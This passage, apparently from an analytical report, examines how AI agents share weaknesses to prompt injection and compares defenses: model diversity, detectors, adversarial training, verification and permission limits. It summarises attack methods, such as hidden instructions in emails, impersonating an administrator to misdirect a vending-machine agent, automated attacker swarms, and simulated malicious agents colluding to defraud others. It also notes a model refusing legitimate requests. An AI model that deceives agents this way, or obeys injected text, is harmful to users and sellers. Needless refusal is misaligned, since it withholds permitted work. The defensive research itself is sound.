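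AI models from different developers also make similar mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate AI models, and among those that shared a developer or base architecture. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 AI models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had chosen wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time.

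Using models from different developers does not always make their errors less similar. In the trading experiments of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the correlation between two AI models' errors rose with their capability, but sharing a developer made no detectable difference. The comparison covered only seven models. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

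The same fact-checking study replaced one AI model's verdicts with those of six different combinations of models. The gain was largest (10.0 points) for the combination whose errors least resembled the original model's, and smallest (3.0 points) for the one whose errors resembled them most. Six combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the results suggest that comparing models' errors is a better way to choose a varied set than comparing their names.

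### How similar is too similar?

Testing whether models fail together requires a baseline for how often they would agree by chance, and the choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose two AI models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, one might expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model has a 60% chance on the rest, they agree 76% of the time, even though neither model's errors depend on the other's.

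In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the answers of 72 AI models to 14,042 questions and of 451 models to 11,994 questions. When they allowed for the difficulty of each question, the apparent excess agreement between models shrank sharply, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real similarity between models. Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the AI models' own answers. When they looked only at OpenAI's models, any question that all of those models got wrong looked hard, so the models seemed independent. The similarity became visible only as they added other developers' models to the comparison. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect in a population of near-copies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

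They recommend choosing a baseline on theoretical grounds, including a varied set of AI models, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines. In the larger dataset, they could not explain some of the similarity by difficulty or subject matter. This remaining similarity followed the models' families and developers.

The same doubt applies to evidence about attacks. The seven browsing agents in the earlier test failed on the same tasks more often than they would have if their weaknesses were unrelated, but some tasks may be easy to attack whichever AI model runs the agent.

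A text that works on every agent, though, is equally useful to a deceiver whatever the reason it works. The choice of baseline affects the explanation for the shared failure, and so whether different training seems likely to help, but it doesn't change how many agents are exposed. Systemic adversarial robustness needs no such baseline because it counts attacks without comparing them with an expected level of agreement. It still depends on which AI models are in the pool and how well the researchers search for attacks.

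### Average losses and joint failures

The earlier example of a misleading sentence showed that mixing AI models can make a complete failure less likely without reducing the average loss. The benefit depends on how strong the models are and how much their weaknesses overlap. Suppose 1% of attacks work on a strong AI model and 10% work on a weak one. Each row of the table covers a million agents, split equally between the models if there are two.

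| AI models in use | Average share of agents fooled | Chance that an attack fools every agent |
|---|---|---|
| One strong | 1% | 1% |
| Two strong, unrelated weaknesses | 1% | 0.01% |
| Two strong, half of the working attacks shared | 1% | 0.5% |
| One strong and one weak, nested weaknesses | 5.5% | 1% |

Consider customers split evenly between two AI models that have unrelated weaknesses and a 1% chance each of being fooled. The chance that all customers are fooled at once is 0.01%, compared with 1% if they all used the same model, but each customer's own risk is still 1%. The benefit goes to whoever bears everyone's losses, such as an insurer or a marketplace that could refund half its customers but not all of them. Customers who choose their own AI model therefore have little reason to provide the variety that would protect the whole system.

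In the last row, the weaknesses are nested, so any attack that beats the strong AI model also beats the weak one. Adding the weak model then gives no protection against a complete failure and raises the average loss more than fivefold. In the prompt injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that real weaknesses are partly nested. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports the same pattern. Attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant model tested, also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

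A company can reduce this problem by mixing only AI models of similar strength. Even then, attacks that work on all of them set a limit on what variety can achieve. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* expresses the limit with a formula:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here N is the number of AI models in the mixture, σ² is the variance of one model's errors, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. Only the first term shrinks as N grows. In the trading experiment, one model had a variance of about 0.021, and no mixture could bring it below 0.010. By the formula, adding a second model lowers the variance to about 0.0155, half of the possible reduction, and using four models lowers it to about 0.0128.

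Diversity protects less when all agents read the same false information. The study also simulated markets in which every AI trader saw commentary that wrongly called the stock overvalued. When all the traders were AI, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the stock's true value as when none were. The study tested three AI models in separate markets, and the commentary misled all of them, so it would probably have misled a mixture of the three too.

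Variety among AI models can lower average losses when deceivers test their attacks first, because a text that works on one model may fail on the others. It can also lower them when splitting the population makes an attack unprofitable, as in the earlier revenue calculation.

Disagreement between agents can also reveal an attack. If agents running on one AI model buy from a page and agents running on another refuse, the page is worth checking. Gradient Institute points out that a shared failure looks like confirmation, because every agent confidently reaches the same conclusion. Extra agents don't help if they share a vulnerability. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested medical systems in which several agents discuss a case, and found that collaboration did not consistently protect the systems from prompt injection.

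### Which differences are worth paying for

Gradient Institute expects variety among agents to require some loss of consistency or efficiency. The agents in *The Clone Game* gave up 6% of their payoff to reduce attack success by about 14 percentage points. If every agent faces one attack, that trade is worthwhile only when a successful attack takes away more than about 43% of an agent's normal payoff (6/14.1). A company that uses several AI models also has to test each one and rely on several developers to fix problems.

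Changing the AI model or how it was trained is the most expensive way to add variety, and a buyer often can't tell how much variety it adds. Two models with different names may have been trained on the outputs of the same third model. Developers could help by disclosing which models' outputs they trained on.

Giving agents different instructions is much easier, but general differences in style seem to give little protection. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether AI models misuse what they remember about a user, tried instructions written in the style of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The style had no systematic effect on failures.

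*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested instructions written to stop a particular attack. They cut the attack's success rate on GPT-4.1-mini from 100% to 1%. An automated attacker that hadn't seen the instructions then found a way around them within 62 queries, and the new attack worked on all 120 held-out tasks. At five cents a query, the search would cost about $3. If every company wrote its own defense, an attacker might have to repeat the search for each one, but that expense would hardly deter anyone who expected to fool thousands of agents.

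A program can also vary the instructions automatically. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) proposes randomizing how each prompt is assembled, including the markers that separate instructions from outside text, so an attacker can't design text around a known layout. The idea resembles the scrambling that Microsoft added to Windows, and it takes almost no extra computation. It should help most against attacks that rely on the layout. It is unlikely to stop a false best-seller claim, which doesn't depend on the layout.

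Differences in tools and permissions usually don't affect whether a text fools an agent, but they limit the harm a fooled agent can do. If only 100,000 of a million agents can spend money, an attacker whose text fools them all can steal from at most 100,000 users. Limiting permissions reduces both the average and the worst-case loss, even if every agent has the same weaknesses. A company could get this benefit while running every agent on one AI model, because it comes from removing permissions that agents don't need.

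## Tests of skepticism as a protection for AI agents

Agents that all run on one AI model can still be hard to deceive if they are suspicious of what they read. A developer can add a detector, a program that scores each page and blocks those that look manipulative. The developer can also set a stricter threshold, so that the agent acts on fewer of the claims it reads, or have the agent check claims against a second source. The most drastic option is to stop outside text from triggering actions at all. All of these measures sometimes interfere with the use of honest pages, so a test of skepticism has to measure how much usefulness the agent loses as well as how many attacks fail.

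### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when manipulative pages are rare. Suppose one page in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of honest pages. For every 1,000 pages, it flags about eleven, of which about one is manipulative. Google's search for hidden instructions had the same problem, since most of its first matches were false alarms.

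Such a detector can do more harm than good. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that losing an honest page does the customer 1 unit of harm and acting on a manipulative one does 9. Over 100,000 pages, the detector prevents 95 deceptions, which avoids 855 units of harm, but blocks 999 honest pages, which causes 999.

A developer can usually choose how suspicious a page must look before the detector blocks it. The table compares the customers' total loss per 100,000 pages at three settings of a hypothetical detector.

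| Share of pages that are manipulative | No detector | Lenient (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.05%) | Medium (95%, 1%) | Strict (99%, 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 320 | 1,044 | 5,004 |
| 1% | 9,000 | 2,750 | 1,440 | 5,040 |
| 20% | 180,000 | 54,040 | 9,800 | 5,800 |

The best setting moves from lenient to strict as deception becomes more common. In general, if p is the manipulative share, b the cost of losing an honest page and d the cost of being deceived, the detector should block a page when its score is more than

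(b/d) × (1 − p)/p

times as likely for a manipulative page as for an honest one. With b = 1 and d = 9, that ratio is 111 when one page in 1,000 is manipulative and 11 when one in 100 is. At 10%, the trust threshold m* from the signalling model, it is 1, so the agent should block any page that looks even slightly more like a manipulative page than an honest one.

Well-adjusted skepticism therefore makes manipulation less successful as it becomes more common (negative frequency dependence), but rare deceivers can still succeed. When one page in 1,000 is manipulative, the best of the three settings lets through 30% of manipulative pages.

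### Training on more attacks

Developers often make an AI model more skeptical by training it on attacks. An automated attacker finds texts that hijack the model, and the developer trains the model to ignore them and finish the user's task. In November 2026, Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on a bigger collection of attacks were easier to hijack.

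*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small AI model called Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained a version of the model on each collection, then tested both versions with three unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 new tasks. They repeated this with a second model, Llama-8B, and with two training methods, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outcomes) and imitation of recorded good behavior. The table shows the success rate of whichever attack worked best.

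| AI model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |

PISmith's collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is large. If the two sets of results were independent samples, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The Llama comparisons are also weak evidence about the effect of collection size, since PISmith found only 1,783 attacks on that model, close to RL-Hammer's 1,671. Zorz adds that the 40 tasks were known weak spots, where simple attacks had already succeeded against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

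The explanation is better supported than the headline. He and colleagues used an AI model to describe how each attack worked, grouped the descriptions into techniques, and measured how well those techniques accounted for attacks from another source. For both programs, this coverage stopped improving early, even as the collections kept growing. Both programs were rewarded for varying their attacks, but the rewards were for differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could earn its reward by changing capital letters.

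He and colleagues then built an attacker that earned an extra reward for each new technique. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other attackers, and training on them gave the best protection in all four comparisons. After reinforcement learning on these attacks, the most successful attack on Qwen3-4B worked 20% of the time. A large collection of attacks is therefore not a problem if it is varied. Training on thousands of rewordings of one trick mostly teaches a model to resist that trick.

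Training also made some agents less useful. Llama-8B finished 40% of ordinary tasks with no attack present before training, but about 16% after imitation training on either of the first two collections. He and colleagues think such agents learn to give up when outside text contains anything that looks like an instruction. Their own training method has the agent check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and it rewards or penalizes individual words instead of only the final outcome. After this training, Llama-8B finished 41% of ordinary tasks, and Qwen3-4B finished 65%, up from 62%.

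### Filters and their side effects

The same study compared defenses that leave the AI model unchanged. These are average results for Qwen3-4B against five kinds of ready-made attack.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks finished under attack | User tasks finished without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 44% | 62% |
| Marking outside text (Spotlighting) | 29% | 43% | 58% |
| Repeating the user's request (Sandwiching) | 17% | 49% | 61% |
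| Detector (PromptGuard) | 10% | 26% | 64% |
| Detector (PIGuard) | 3% | 34% | 64% |
| Planning before reading outside text (CaMeL) | 2% | 37% | 58% |
| Training with the PIPETTE method | 0.5% | 58% | 65% |

Neither detector hurt performance on ordinary tasks, but under attack, agents with either detector finished fewer tasks than agents with no defense. When a detector finds a suspicious sentence in an email or page, it discards the whole thing, including the information the user needed. A seller who can't hijack an agent might still profit by planting suspicious text in the reviews of a rival's headphones, so that detectors discard the rival's page.

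Ready-made attacks also make detectors look better than they are. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the detector PIGuard blocked every ready-made attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of attacks succeeded once a program adapted them to the defense. Attacks worked considerably better when the user's request was vague. A request for "good headphones", for example, gives the agent little to check a page's suggestions against.

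### What AI developers report

OpenAI trains attacking and defending AI models against each other. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that earns rewards when its attacks succeed and defenders that earn rewards for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. When the attacker faced only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used a varied group of defenders.

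OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In an automated exercise modeled on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection contest, with safeguards outside the model switched off, fewer than 4% of attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. The model also resisted every human-written attack from that contest. On harder sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, it resisted between just over half and 89% of the attacks.

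Anthropic has reported a similar improvement. According to VentureBeat, an attacker that adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against a browser agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's other safeguards. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

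Some of this protection seems to have little effect on an agent's usefulness. Google DeepMind (2025) said that training Gemini to ignore injected instructions had not significantly affected its normal work. Caution about users' own requests, however, can make an agent less useful. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones.

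### A simulated fraud ring

In most of these tests, a single agent faces a single attacker. *When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social media platform with 100 honest agents and 10 malicious ones. The malicious agents posted fraudulent offers, drew honest agents into private conversations and asked them for money. When malicious agents running on the AI model DeepSeek-R1 could coordinate in secret, they defrauded 41% of the honest agents, compared with 17% when they could not.

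Ren and colleagues tried three defenses. The table shows the results when the malicious agents ran on a different model, DeepSeek-V3.

| Defense | Honest agents defrauded | Private conversations ending in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Warning labels on posts and chats | 15% → 10% | 45.8% → 50.0% |
| A monitoring agent that bans suspects | 15% → 3% | 45.8% → 6.7% |
| Honest agents warning one another | 15% → 2% | 45.8% → 12.5% |

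Warnings reduced the number of victims, but the share of private conversations that ended in fraud rose by four percentage points. Ren and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the malicious agents adapted. The evidence is weak, because a dozen or so victims imply only a few dozen conversations, so the rise could easily be chance. The warnings may also have scared off the warier agents, leaving the more gullible ones in the conversations. When the malicious agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, warnings reduced both the number of victims and the share of conversations that ended in fraud.

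The monitoring agent caught 74.5% of the malicious agents and never flagged an honest one. That is a good result, but about one agent in eleven was malicious, which made the task easier than it would be on a real platform, where malicious users would be much rarer. If one user in 1,000 were malicious and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of honest users, only about 7% of its bans would be correct. A simulation with 100 honest agents is too small to reliably detect a 1% error rate.

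Having honest agents warn one another worked about as well as the monitor, even when only half of them took part. A developer could similarly warn copies, without needing the victims to persuade anyone.

The study also varied the number of potential victims, which is rare in experiments on AI agents. Ten malicious agents defrauded 12 of 100 honest agents, 15 of 200 and 7 of 500. More honest agents did not mean more victims, probably because each fraud took a long conversation and the malicious agents could hold only a limited number of them. When Ren and colleagues multiplied both groups by ten, the share defrauded stayed about the same (16.5%, compared with 18% in the smaller groups), so the number of victims rose roughly ninefold. A web page can deceive many agents without a separate conversation with each, so these results apply best to deceivers who have to work on each victim individually.

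### One update for every copy

A developer can use an attack on one copy to protect all of them. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this. Google keeps a central catalog of new attacks found by staff, automated attackers and outside researchers, and generates variations of each one to train and test its defenses. For urgent threats, it can change a setting, such as a rule about which tools an agent may use in sequence. Gavish says this is faster than retraining but doesn't say how long either takes.

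OpenAI's releases give a rough idea of how long retraining takes. Wallace and colleagues say that over six months, OpenAI trained each production model from GPT-5.2 onward using successive versions of its attacker. If that covers five releases, up to GPT-5.6, improved resistance reached users about every six weeks. Copies of older versions don't benefit. When OpenAI replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks, some succeeded nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

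In the earlier example, an attack that cost $20,000 to develop earned $50,000 a week from ten million copies. A fix within a day would limit the attacker's earnings to about $7,000, less than the attack cost to develop, but a fix after six weeks would let the attacker earn $300,000. However, a quick fix may block only one wording of the attack, and the attacker can write another.

Developers don't fix flaws that they consider someone else's responsibility. In October 2025, Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* reported that invisible text in emails and calendar invitations could carry hidden instructions to Gemini. Google dismissed this as social engineering, meaning trickery that users are responsible for avoiding. Every copy that summarized such emails shared the weakness.

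Updates can also spread new weaknesses. VentureBeat notes that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's tests of attacks on coding agents.

Identical copies also raise the same false alarms. If a million agents used unrelated detectors that each wrongly flagged 1% of honest pages, every honest seller would lose about 1% of its visits from agents. If they all used the same detector, 1% of honest sellers would lose all of those visits and the rest would lose none. The average loss is the same, but the unlucky sellers could go out of business, and customers would have no other agent to show that the page was harmless. One correction could restore all the lost visits if the seller finds out why its sales have stopped and can reach someone able to fix the problem.

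### Verification and limits on actions

Detectors and training both depend on judging whether a text is deceptive. Verification relies on evidence a deceiver can't easily forge, such as proof of who sent a message. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a real vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator in a message and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and cancel another customer's order. A system that checked which account had sent the message would have stopped this without judging the wording.

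AI models can't reliably make that check on their own, because their training to favor genuine instructions gives them only "a preference, not a partition", as Rijo puts it in *Explaining prompt injection* (2026). A firmer separation has to come from the software around the model. In CaMeL, one of the defenses in the PIPETTE comparison, one AI model plans the task from the user's request alone, and another model, which has no tools, reads the outside text. A hidden instruction then can't add a payment to the plan. But the agent also can't easily change its plan when it reads something useful, which helps explain why it finished fewer tasks.

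Limits on an agent's permissions reduce the deceiver's gain (g) rather than the success rate. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security researcher Ariel Fogel recommends Meta's "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent needs human approval to have all three of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one session. Fogel warns that some attacks need only two of these. He also describes attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attacker needed.

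Human approval also has a base-rate problem. If an agent interrupts its user eleven times for each real attack, the user will probably start approving requests without reading them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes measuring how often a defense asks for approval. It also proposes tests with attackers who know the rules, forge labels that show where information came from, or try to talk the user into approving an action. The paper leaves open whether limits on actions would withstand such attackers or fail as earlier defenses did.

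Reducing the deceiver's gain lets agents trust more. In the signalling model, the equilibrium acceptance rate at 20,000 copies was 10% when each success earned the deceiver $5. If limits on spending or refunds cut that gain to 50 cents, deceivers at the same number of copies break even only when agents accept every claim. But with the same 50-cent gain, the acceptance rate falls back to 10% at 200,000 copies. A partial limit therefore delays the effect of adding copies, but removing the gain entirely works for any number of them.

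None of this stops an agent from recommending the wrong headphones, because the user asked it to recommend headphones. Rijo describes a test in which changing only a product's image raised the share of agents selecting that product from 10% to 77%. The page's text, ratings and layout stayed the same, so a filter that reads only text would have detected no change. The same tests included attacks that left the shopper with an acceptable product but disadvantaged a competing seller.

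A marketplace could publish verified sales figures, so that agents could check best-seller claims against them and ignore what sellers say about their own popularity. This kind of skepticism is stronger than distrusting all such claims because it keeps the information in the true ones. It depends on an honest marketplace operator, and it doesn't cover claims that no record can settle, such as which headphones are the most comfortable.

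### Stability or an arms race

Skepticism might stabilize the numbers of agents and deceivers. Detectors can become stricter as deception spreads, one report of an attack can protect every copy, and each new defense makes attacks more expensive to develop. Deceivers with little to gain should then stop trying. Attacks on Gray Swan's contest scenarios once worked on every AI model but now rarely work on the newest ones.

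The opposing view is that skepticism teaches deceivers to deceive better. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 16 attacking agents that shared notes and results. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make an AI model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted the first 150 attempts.

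| Defender | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% |

Every defender did worst against the strongest attacker. With up to 320 attempts, the attackers beat even Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that attackers will improve along with AI models, so developers can't rely on training alone.

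When each Gemini model in the table faces an attacker of its own generation, resistance goes from 17% to 82%, 73% and 87% across successive models. Defenders seem to have at least kept up with attackers, although these results cover only four models from one developer. Copies that nobody updates can lose most of their protection as attackers improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted attackers of its own generation in 82% of scenarios, but resisted Gemini 4 Argon in only 31%.

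These tests may make agents look more vulnerable than they are, because Google switched off the safeguards outside the AI model, and an agent that takes a harmless unrelated action might still refuse to steal. But they also show how little a working attack might cost to develop. At the earlier price of five cents per private test, 320 attempts cost $16. If a third of such searches succeed, each working attack costs about $50, excluding the cost of running the attacking agents. Even if extra safeguards meant that only 1% of copies accepted the attack, an attacker who gained $5 per success would break even at 1,000 copies. To deter the same attacker from attacking a million copies, skepticism would have to make attacks a thousand times as expensive to develop.
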